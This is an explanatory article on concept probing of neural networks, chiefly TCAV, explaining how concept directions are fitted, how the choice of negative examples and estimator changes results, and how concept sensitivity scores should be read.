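# Concept probing of neural networks and how the choice of negative examples changes its results

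## What concept probing is and what it can show

Concept probing is a way of studying a trained neural network through ideas that people already have words for, such as stripes, redness or a patient's sex. An analyst collects inputs that show the concept and others to contrast with them, records the network's internal activations for both sets, and fits a direction from the contrasting inputs towards the concept. The analyst then measures how the network's output changes along that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, and tried it on image classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), also ran it on an income predictor, language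 models with film reviews, and models that combine images with text.

Concept examples are inputs that show the concept, and negatives are the inputs they are contrasted with. The direction depends on both sets, although its label (such as "striped") describes only the concept examples.

### Activations, logits, gradients and linear classifiers

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that input's activation at that layer. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and three mark a point in a room. A list of 768 numbers, a standard length for an image model, marks a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where distance and direction work the same way.

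An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. If the other logits stay the same, a higher zebra logit means a higher probability of "zebra". The later layers compute the logits from the activation, so every point in activation space has a zebra logit.

The gradient of the logit at a point lists how fast the logit changes along each coordinate. Multiplying the gradient by any direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives the rate of change in that direction. If the sum is positive, a small step in that direction raises the logit.

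A linear classifier separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The boundary's normal vector is at right angles to it and points along the shortest path across.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the boundary between striped and other pictures has the normal vector (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra logit has the gradient (2, −1) at one photograph's activation, the dot product of the two vectors is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the logit. At another photograph's activation, the gradient might be (−1, 0.5). The dot product is then −0.5, so the same step lowers the logit.

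### From heatmaps and probes to concepts

Before TCAV, a common way to explain an image classifier was a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks each pixel by its importance to the class output. Kim and colleagues objected that a heatmap covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know how the model recognizes zebras in general has to look through many heatmaps and form an impression. They also objected that the person can't choose which concept the map picks up. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) add in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful heatmap shows where the model's evidence is in the picture, but not what it is. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, the model could be responding to the stripes, the black and white coloring, or the shape of the flank.

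Kim and colleagues tested how well people read heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word printed in them, sometimes the right word and sometimes a random one. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether it relied more on the image or on the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at heatmaps from these networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they rated themselves very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores closely matched the approximate ground truth from the accuracy measurements. These results count against the two heatmap methods tested, but they are weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, since the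 workers did not interpret any TCAV scores.

Researchers used linear classifiers to probe networks before TCAV. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer, without changing the network, to predict the network's own classes. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They noted that one could also fit probes to other labels, to find out whether a given part of a model contains information about any chosen factor. Kim and colleagues took up this idea in TCAV, let the user define the factor by examples, and also measured how the network's output changes along the direction the classifier provides.

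### The procedure with stripes and zebras

To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst first gathers pictures of striped things. The pictures need not show zebras or come from the network's training data. In some of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine. For comparison, the analyst also needs random negatives, which are pictures drawn at random from a general pool, usually the training data.

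The analyst then chooses a layer, runs both sets of pictures through the network up to that layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction is the normal vector of the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV), and there are several ways to fit it. None of them requires retraining the network.

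For each photograph in a set of zebra photographs, the analyst then uses the multiplication described above to compute the rate at which the zebra logit changes along the concept direction. This rate is the photograph's concept sensitivity. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive concept sensitivity. A score of 0.9 means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit, by any amount, for nine photographs in ten. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

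Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even two random sets, so a single score is not enough to establish a finding. The analyst therefore repeats the test many times, each time drawing new random negatives, fitting a new direction and computing a new score. Kim and colleagues typically made 500 runs and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. With this procedure they found "striped" important for zebras and "red" for fire engines in two well-known image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They also found "female" highly relevant to the class "apron".

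### Encoded, used, discriminatory

People often conflate three claims when interpreting the apron result, though each needs its own evidence: that a layer of the network encodes sex, that the apron output responds to it, and that the model treats women and men differently because of it.

The linear classifier tests for **encoding**. If it can sort new pictures, which were not used to fit it, into striped and other pictures, then the information is in the layer and a linear rule can extract it. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A classifier can also succeed on a network that has not learned anything. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, before training it, and the random layers alone reduced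 the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The untrained network encoded the digits in this sense, but it had no working output that could use the information.

Researchers use the derivatives to assess whether the network uses the concept, and they count the positive ones to get a figure for the whole class. The linear classifier's accuracy cannot show whether the concept is used, because an activation can carry information from earlier processing that no later computation draws on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, calls this information "leftover". For example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported that language models' sentence representations encoded linguistic properties that the main task did not require.

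Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes on a plain background. They fitted probes for the count at each layer, and separately copied the activation of a single patch from one image's run into another's to see whether the predicted count changed accordingly. In the last layers, a probe could decode the count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, yet copying the activation of one could change the prediction from one object to two. The study tested one model on a toy task with 20 pairs of images, but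 a single clear case is enough to show that both high and low probe accuracy can mislead about what a network uses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that researchers should link information in one part of a network to later states or behaviour, most commonly by removing or altering that information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. Concept sensitivity is a very mild test of this type, because the analyst uses the gradient to calculate the effect of an infinitesimal change without making it.

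The derivative is taken along a direction that may represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Because the network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, they thought it unlikely that it relied on colour. They attributed the score to entanglement, meaning that the direction for "red" also responded to triangles. Even with perfect accuracy, red could still have made a small contribution that never changed a decision, but an analyst who looked only at the high score would have misjudged what the class depends on.

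TCAV does not test for **discrimination**, because none of its steps compares how the model treats different people. Showing discrimination requires comparing outputs or error rates between groups, then arguing what causes any gap. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use a small example to show why a model can encode a characteristic without treating people differently because of it. Sorting marks by colour and sorting them by shape can use the same two features with different weights. Anyone can then recover shape from the colour classifier's features, although shape has no effect on how it sorts colours. Similarly, a disease model may encode a patient's race without using it to predict disease.

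*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reported that models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images encode age, race and sex, and it presented this encoding as a source of performance gaps between groups. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well a linear probe recovers an attribute, how much removing the attribute's linear trace worsens predictions of chest findings, and how much performance differs between groups. For race, removal lowered performance by 0.0015 on average, while the gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures do not refute the earlier claim for models trained end to end, because the study used linear classifiers on top of frozen networks and its removal method leaves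 nonlinear traces in place. They do make it unsafe to infer one of the three quantities from another. A performance gap between groups does not prove discrimination either. In the same data, the frequency of a chest finding differed between racial groups by up to 20 percentage points, which can produce uneven results by itself.

### A new draw and a new kind of negative

The concept direction depends on the model, the concept and the negative examples, which the analyst chooses. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a practitioner who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, with the same model and the same concept. The first score would indicate that the concept tends to push the model towards the class, while the second would indicate no consistent effect.

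In that example, the analyst only drew a new random sample from the same pool. An analyst can also change the kind of negative, for instance from random pictures to pictures that resemble the concept examples. The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from the average activation of the concept examples. A new draw changes the negatives' average slightly, and this change tends to shrink as the samples get larger. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of the direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random negatives. (The TCAV score can stay unsteady for longer.) A new kind of negative has a different average, so larger samples make the fitted direction settle on a different result, and repeating the runs does not remove the difference.

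Nicolson and colleagues found this second problem in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They fitted directions for clinical signs such as irregular blood vessels, first against random skin images and then against images that experts had labelled as free of the sign. The random negatives produced poor classifiers, with accuracies of 50–65%. The labelled negatives raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the directions for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other direction. They suspected that the shared negatives caused this, and concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for the clinical signs.

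The choice of negatives matters just as much for a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that law or policy forbids using in certain decisions. Suppose an analyst fits a direction for "female" using random photographs as negatives, many of which contain no people. The direction then points towards people in general as well as towards women, so if the apron logit rises along it, the reason may be the presence of a person. Photographs of men in similar clothes and settings would serve as matched negatives, which resemble the concept examples in everything but the concept. With these, "person" is present on both sides and largely cancels out. If an audit reports a score of 0.8 for "female" without describing its negatives, readers cannot tell whether the model responds to women or to people in general.

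## Fitting a concept direction

There are several ways to fit a concept direction, and they can give different results even with the same network, concept examples and negatives. The resulting directions nearly agree in some layers but differ by 40 degrees or more in others. A difference that large can reverse the sign of a concept's apparent effect.

### From examples to activations

The analyst first gathers concept examples, typically 30 to 70. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Broden, a labelled image collection that many studies draw concepts from, averages about 50 examples per concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples on three image classifiers. They recommend at least 60, because accuracy stayed high above that number.

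The analyst then chooses a layer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that simple concepts such as colours and edges tend to appear in early layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. Results can differ between layers, so analysts often test several.

Many layers produce a grid of numbers, which the analyst has to turn into a single list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, for example, produces 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid laid over the picture. Flattening the grid gives one list of 100,352 numbers. Pooling it, usually by averaging over the 49 cells, gives a list of 2,048. Flattening preserves position, so the direction may come to depend on where the stripes were in the pictures. Pooling loses that information but leaves far fewer numbers to estimate from a few dozen pictures.

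Before fitting, the analyst sets aside some concept examples and some negative examples as a test set. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted each direction on 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, then tested it on other pictures. Accuracy on the training pictures would not show whether the classifier had learned the concept, because a flat boundary in a space with 100,352 dimensions can almost always separate 120 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

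After the fit, the analyst checks that the vector points towards the concept examples, meaning that their average activation has a larger dot product with it than the negatives' average does. If the vector points the other way, every concept sensitivity changes sign and a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. The analyst then scales the vector to length one. This does not change the TCAV score, which depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, but it allows a fair comparison of their sizes along different directions in the same layer.

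### The estimators

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of inputs, *a*ᵢ is the activation of input *i*, and *t*ᵢ is +1 for a concept example and −1 for a negative. Fitting determines a vector *w* and a constant *b*, which shifts the boundary.

A linear **support vector machine** (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the widest strip between the two sets. It minimises

(1/*n*) Σ max(0, 1 − *t*ᵢ(*w*·*a*ᵢ + *b*)) + λ‖*w*‖²

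The first term is zero for every point on the correct side and outside the margin. The remaining points, called support vectors, determine the direction. The second term penalises a long *w*, and λ sets how heavily. Most points in activation space are support vectors, whereas in a plane only a handful might be. Across seven networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that 52–88% of the concept activations and 79–100% of the random ones were support vectors. The original TCAV code fits an SVM by default.

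**Penalised logistic regression**, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe as the prominent classifier in the official TCAV repository, models the probability that an activation belongs to a concept example as 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)). It minimises

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + *e*^(−*t*ᵢ(*w*·*a*ᵢ + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖²

In logistic regression, every point has some influence, though points that the classifier already classifies correctly with confidence have little. The penalty is necessary because, if a boundary separates the sets perfectly, a longer *w* always improves the first term, so without a penalty its length would grow forever. The penalty also affects the direction of *w*, which is close to that of the widest-margin boundary when λ is very small and close to the difference between the two sets' averages when λ is very large. Two analysts who both report "logistic regression" may therefore have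 fitted noticeably different directions if they used different values of λ.

The **difference of means** is simply

*v* = *m*_C − *m*_N

where *m*_C is the average activation of the concept examples and *m*_N that of the negatives. Pahde and colleagues call this the pattern direction and derive it by turning the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. They predict the activation from the label, and fit each coordinate separately by least squares. The fitted slopes form a vector that describes how the average activation changes when the label changes, and with two labels this vector is exactly *m*_C − *m*_N, apart from its length. The method has no λ to tune. It also ignores how the coordinates vary together, which is the information a classifier exploits.

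**FastCAV** uses

*v* ∝ *m*_C − *m*_all

where *m*_all is the average over both sets together. If the sets are equally large, *m*_all lies halfway between the two averages, and *v* is half the difference of means. Unequal sets change only the length, because *m*_C − *m*_all equals *m*_C − *m*_N multiplied by the negatives' share of the inputs. Once scaled to length one, FastCAV and the difference of means are the same vector. FastCAV adds a boundary through *m*_all, which turns the direction into a classifier that the analyst can test.

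Schmalwasser and colleagues also work out when this vector should match a classifier's. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together within each set. If each set has the same spread in every direction, the matrix does not change the vector's direction, and the two methods agree. An SVM is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis on its support vectors alone, so it should also agree when most points are support vectors. The team calls these assumptions strong and does not expect them to hold in practice.

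### What FastCAV saves

In tests on eight image classifiers, using 48 concepts from Broden and 30 fresh random sets for each, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than a linear SVM, and at most 63.6 times faster. At the layer of ResNet-50 just before the output, FastCAV took 0.3 seconds to fit one direction, compared with 13.8 seconds for the SVM. At that rate, the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically made per concept would take under three minutes with FastCAV and almost two hours with the SVM.

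The comparison was fair to the SVM because the team used the fastest of three implementations it had tried. An analyst could also save much of the time by using another classifier, such as ridge regression, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. In a smaller test, ridge regression was faster than the SVM on all eight models, though FastCAV was still about 20 to 56 times faster than ridge regression.

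FastCAV's speed came with little loss of accuracy. On new pictures, its average accuracy ranged from 82% to 95% across the models, and the SVM's ranged from 81% to 93% on the seven models for which it finished within four days. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions was between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. When the team repeated some of the original TCAV tests on GoogLeNet, both methods led to the same broad conclusions, for example that "red" mattered most for fire engines out of four colours.

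### Separating the sets and following the concept

A sensitivity test requires the direction in which activations move when the concept is added to an input. A classifier may give a different direction, because it finds the one along which activations from the concept examples and the negative examples overlap least.

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1's activation is the concept's value (1 if the picture has stripes, 0 if it doesn't) plus noise, and unit 2's activation is the same noise alone. A striped picture with noise of 3 has the activation (4, 3), and a plain picture with noise of 5 has the activation (5, 5). Unit 1 is higher for the plain picture, so it can't reliably identify stripes on its own. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the noise and leaves 1 for the striped picture and 0 for the plain one. The classifier therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which classifies every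 picture correctly.

Adding stripes to the plain picture, however, would move its activation from (5, 5) to (6, 5), a change in the direction (1, 0). Stripes don't affect unit 2. The classifier gives that unit a negative weight only because doing so cancels the noise.

Suppose the class output depends only on unit 2, so its gradient is (0, 1). Stripes cannot affect this output, but the dot product of (0, 1) and (1, −1) is −1, so the classifier's direction gives a negative sensitivity for every picture and a TCAV score of 0. An analyst would conclude that stripes count strongly against the class. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly 0.

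The difference of means is (1, 0) if the noise has the same average in both sets. In a finite sample the averages never match exactly, and the small difference gives the sensitivity a slight positive or negative value that varies from fit to fit. Noise that is correlated with the concept is a bigger problem. If the striped pictures also tend to be brighter than the negatives, the difference of means includes the whole brightness difference, and only a better choice of negatives can remove it.

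Pahde and colleagues, who take the argument from research on brain imaging, prove that SVMs and logistic regression tend to behave like the classifier in this example. In their model the concept moves activations along (1, 0), a shared source of noise with variance 1 moves both units together, and each unit also has independent noise of its own, with variance σ². If the shared noise affects both units equally, the weights that produce the least noisy score are

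(1, −0.5/(σ² + 0.5))

As σ² approaches zero, the weights approach (1, −1). With σ² = 0.1, the second weight is −0.83, and the fitted direction is 40 degrees from the concept's. With σ² = 10, the second weight is only −0.05, because subtracting unit 2 would add more noise than it removes. The error depends on how much noise the units share, and an analyst cannot tell this from the concept's label or the classifier's accuracy.

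A classifier's direction also depends on the scale of the units. If unit 1's activations are multiplied by 1,000, the concept changes them by 1,000 times as much, so the unit's component in the concept direction should also become 1,000 times larger. The difference of means scales this way, but an unpenalised logistic regression gives the unit a weight 1,000 times smaller, since a smaller weight now has the same effect on the score. Rescaling the activations before the fit improved the classifiers' directions in the team's experiments, but the difference of means remained closer to the true direction.

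### Tests with known concept directions

To see how much this matters for TCAV, Pahde and colleagues first ran a test in two dimensions. They gave a linear model the weights (1, −1) and let the concept move activations along (1, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 0, so the concept had no effect on the output. They then rotated the direction of the noise without changing the model. The sensitivity along the SVM's direction changed with the noise, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at 0.

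The true direction in a trained network is usually unknown, so the team built cases where they could measure it. They used FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds built from interchangeable parts, to create ten classes. A single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class. The other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part to classify the birds. For each bird, the team replaced this part with another and recorded the change in the activation as the true concept direction. They made similar pairs from skin photographs with and without an inserted timestamp, and from X-rays of children's hands with and without added brightness.

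In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true directions than the SVM's vector on all three datasets. The SVM separated the two sets better. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison favours the difference of means. Averaging the measured changes over many pairs gives the difference between two averages, which is nearly what that method computes. The measured change is still the right standard for a sensitivity test.

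The TCAV scores are a more independent check. Since the networks had to use the defining parts, the scores for these parts should be far from 0.5, and the maximum distance is 0.5. With the difference of means, the average distance over the ten classes reached this maximum on VGG16 and on EfficientNet-B0, a smaller and newer network. It was smaller on both networks with each of the four classifiers tested (an SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and lasso, a variant that sets many weights to zero). On ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. The team attributes this to that network's sensitivity being spread over the whole picture, which leaves less room for noise from irrelevant regions.

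This measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, so it does not show whether the sign was right. The team's sensitivity maps show an SVM direction with the wrong sign. In pictures of birds whose wings defined the class, VGG16 responded positively at the wing, but noise elsewhere in the picture outweighed that response and made the total negative. The usual significance test did little to detect such errors. When the team fitted each direction 500 times on different random subsets, the scores from all the methods differed significantly from 0.5, with few exceptions.

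A third experiment used the directions to repair networks. The team had added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in the training data to encourage the networks to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained each network further while penalising its sensitivity along the fitted timestamp direction. If the direction is accurate, the network should stop relying on timestamps. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures that all had timestamps.

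| Network | Further training without a penalty | Penalty along the SVM's direction | Penalty along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 73% |

Accuracy on clean pictures changed by at most two percentage points. The difference of means had the best result on all four networks, but by a wide margin only on VGG16. Logistic regression came within two points of it on ResNet-50 and the transformer. When the team removed the effect of real sticking plasters in skin photographs, all the methods gave similar accuracy, partly because some of the networks had hardly relied on the plasters.

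These results favour the difference of means for measuring sensitivity. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether an input shows the concept, since that task only requires separating the two sets.

### What held-out accuracy shows

High accuracy on the test set is evidence that the layer encodes whatever distinguishes the concept examples from these particular negatives. If accuracy is close to 50%, the direction does not reliably separate the two sets, and the analyst should not compute a TCAV score from it. Accuracy is hard to judge on a small test set. With ten concept examples and ten negatives, the accuracy of a direction that is no better than chance averages 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a result of 65% could easily occur by chance.

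High accuracy does not show that the vector follows the concept. In the two-unit example, the misleading direction (1, −1) had perfect accuracy. In the FunnyBirds experiment, most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new pictures, including on the networks where their TCAV scores fell short. Equally accurate directions can also be far apart. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests on the layer just before the output of ResNet-50, FastCAV and the SVM both sorted 98% of new pictures correctly, but the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. On RegNetY, a larger network, the accuracies were 97% and 98%, and the angle was about 48 degrees.

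Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because even a correct direction can score low. If the noise in the two-unit example has a standard deviation of 5, the correct direction, (1, 0), sorts only 54% of new pictures correctly, because the noise is much larger than the difference of 1. At one layer of a vision transformer, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept and FastCAV 55%. They suspect that in such cases the two averages lie close together compared with the spread of the points. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of directions, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

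Whether to trust the difference of means should depend on its accuracy. With noise of that size and 60 pictures in each set, chance alone shifts the difference between the two averages by about 0.9 in each unit, almost as much as the concept's own effect. The estimate is correct on average over many fits, but any single one can point well away from (1, 0). When a classifier succeeds and the difference of means fails, the layer contains the information, but neither vector is a safe basis for a sensitivity test. More examples would improve the difference of means, but the classifier's direction would still differ from the concept's.

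### Concept regions and other non-linear methods

The methods above all assume that a flat boundary can separate the concept examples from the negatives. Crabbé and van der Schaar dropped this assumption in 2022 with concept activation regions. Wenkmann and Garreau explain that this method replaces the linear classifier with a kernel SVM, which can have a curved boundary. The SVM scores a new activation by its similarity to the support vectors, so it can enclose a concept whose examples form several separate clusters. Another method, Concept Gradient, represents the concept with a non-linear function of the activation.

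With a curved boundary, the concept no longer has a single direction. The shortest path across the boundary points a different way at each place, so the analyst cannot summarise the concept in one vector, compare two concepts by the angle between them, or penalise a single direction as in the timestamp experiment. A kernel also has its own settings, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a few dozen examples are not much data for choosing them. A curved boundary does not solve the problem of cancelled noise either. The classifier is still fitted to separate the examples, and its greater flexibility gives it more ways to do so using features that the concept does not affect.

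## Measuring the model's sensitivity along the direction

After finding a concept direction, the analyst measures how the class output changes along it. TCAV does this for each input in a class, then combines the results into a single number.

### From one input to a class

Let *a* be an input's activation, *v* the concept direction scaled to length one, and *h*(*a*) the class logit that the later layers compute from *a*. Kim and colleagues define the input's concept sensitivity as a limit:

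*S* = lim_(ε→0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε

In words, move the activation a distance ε towards the concept, divide the change in the logit by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. Where *h* is smooth, this limit equals the dot product of the gradient and the direction:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

One backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient, which then serves for every concept direction at that layer.

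The TCAV score is the share of class inputs with *S* > 0. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has three photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 |
| B | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10 |
| C | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 + 0 = 0.12 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The mean sensitivity is 0.04.

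The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If B's gradient were ten times as long, its sensitivity would be −1.0 and the mean would fall to −0.26, but the score would still be 2/3. A step towards the concept would then lower the logit on average, even though most of the photographs have positive sensitivities. If A's sensitivity were 0.001, A would still count as much as C. A would also be a borderline input, because a small change in the direction could make its sensitivity negative and cut the score from 2/3 to 1/3.

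### Reading the score

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reading of the scale: a value near 1 means that the concept mostly raises the class output, a value near 0 that it mostly lowers it, and a value near 0.5 that it is neutral. But a concept with strong effects can also score 0.5, for example if half the photographs have a sensitivity of 5 and the other half −5.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. In the two-unit example of cancelled noise, stripes had no effect on the class output. Every picture had a sensitivity of −1 along the classifier's misleading direction and would have a sensitivity of 0 along the correct one, but the score is 0 in both cases. Reporting the shares of positive, negative and zero sensitivities separately would distinguish them.

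The score does not measure how strong an effect is. If the later layers are linear, the gradient is the same for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity and the score must be 0 or 1, even if the effect is weak. In ResNet-50, for example, only averaging and a linear layer come between the last convolutional layer and the logits. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that scores became more extreme towards the output, which they attributed to the later layers being closer to linear. This makes it harder to interpret Kim and colleagues' finding that a race concept gave a stronger signal for the class "ping-pong ball" in layers nearer the output. The network may have relied on the concept more directly there, but scores would tend towards 0 or 1 in those layers anyway.

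A score of 0.9 for stripes means that adding a tiny amount of the concept would raise the zebra logit for nine in ten photographs labelled as zebras, whether or not the network recognises them. The score does not measure the share of predictions that the concept caused, or the share that would be wrong if the stripes were gone. The derivative does not describe the effect of removing the concept, and a logit can rise without changing the predicted class.

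A class can become less probable even when its sensitivity is positive. Suppose a network has only the classes "zebra" and "horse", and gives a photograph a 60% probability of showing a zebra. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.1 and the horse logit at a rate of 0.5, the photograph's sensitivity for "zebra" is positive. But the probability of "zebra" depends on the zebra logit minus the horse logit, which falls at a rate of 0.4, so the probability falls at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.1.

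### Keeping the size of the sensitivities

Kim and colleagues chose the sign count because it is easy to interpret, and they noted that one could use the magnitudes instead. The simplest way to use them is to average the sensitivities. (Adding them up ranks the concepts within a class the same way, but larger classes get larger sums.) In an average, strong responses count for more than weak ones, and inputs with sensitivities near zero barely matter, so a small change in the direction moves the mean only slightly.

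A few extreme inputs can dominate the mean sensitivity, and sensitivities with opposite signs cancel out. In the example with three photographs, every sensitivity had an absolute value of at least 0.10, but the mean was 0.04. The mean of the absolute values, 0.107, would reveal the cancellation but not the sign of the effect.

The mean also has a unit, logit change per unit of distance in activation space. Activations lie much farther apart in some layers than in others, so a mean of 0.04 in one layer may represent a larger effect than 0.4 in another. The sign count has no unit. Schnoor and colleagues propose a compromise that replaces the sign with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero adds about half as much to the count as a large positive one.

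### Taking a finite step

The derivative at an activation describes only how the class output changes for small steps. Suppose a step of length *t* towards the concept changes the output by 0.2*t* − 0.05*t*². The slope at *t* = 0 is 0.2, so the sensitivity is positive, but a step of length 10 lowers the output by 3.

Pfau and colleagues therefore take an actual step in their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). If *p*(*a*) is the class probability that the network computes from the activation *a*, the sensitivity of an input is

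*s* = *p*(*a* + α*v*) − *p*(*a*)

where α is the step size, 10 in their experiments. The score for a class is the share of inputs with *s* ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Here a zero counts as positive, the opposite of the TCAV convention, and a concept with no effect at all on any input would get the highest possible score.

A finite step can capture curvature in the later layers, but it requires choosing α, and a long step may produce an activation that no real input would. Since the correct sensitivity is unknown in practice, Pfau and colleagues suggest a step that changes the probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1.

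They compared the two methods on pictures where they could measure the effect of a concept directly. In one test, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in a set of lymph node images, which gave the network a reason to treat contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test picture by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. At the earliest of four layers, RCAV put 92% of pairs of pictures in the right order of sensitivity, while TCAV's derivatives ordered 45% correctly, no better than guessing. At the other three layers, RCAV ordered 83–91% of pairs correctly and TCAV 68–70%.

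Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its straight-line approximation of the later layers, but their test of different step sizes points to another explanation. As the step grew from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in probability grew in proportion, from 0.00002 to 0.0002 and 0.002, which suggests that the network was nearly linear over that range. With the smallest step, RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly in the layer where TCAV ordered 45% correctly.

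The advantage may come largely from measuring a probability instead of a logit. In a two-class network, raising the logit by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to about 99.1%. The probabilities of two pictures with the same logit sensitivity can therefore change by very different amounts, and the test measured changes in the prediction. Testing a derivative of the probability, which takes as little computation as TCAV's derivative, would show how much the larger step adds.

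RCAV did much worse on pictures of clothes that Pfau and colleagues had covered with textures such as spirals and zigzags. It ordered only 64% of pairs correctly, while TCAV, at 53%, was again close to guessing. They traced RCAV's drop to the activations, which moved in different directions for different pictures when the texture changed. By their measure, the best single direction captured only 24–44% of the change, depending on the layer, compared with 37–84% for contrast. If a concept has no common direction, neither a derivative nor a finite step along one vector can measure its effect well.

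### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that they also used to study heatmaps. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different proportion of wrong captions. At 30%, for example, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right one. They fitted an "image" direction from pictures of the class and a "caption" direction from pictures in which they shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

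Accuracy on pictures without captions served as the reference. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy was low when the training captions were reliable, and both accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept rose as the captions became noisier. Although the score is not an effect size, it followed the networks' reliance on the image in this case.

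The reference is only approximate. A network that classifies pictures correctly without captions can evidently use the image, but it may still rely on the caption when there is one. The two concepts were also unusually easy to separate compared with concepts such as sex or age, because the caption occupied a fixed part of the picture and the team could remove it completely.

The 50 people who were right 52% of the time with heatmaps saw maps from only two of the four noise settings, made with two heatmap methods. Whenever one method showed the right answer, the other did not, so the 52% reflects the methods' disagreement as well as people's difficulty in reading the maps.

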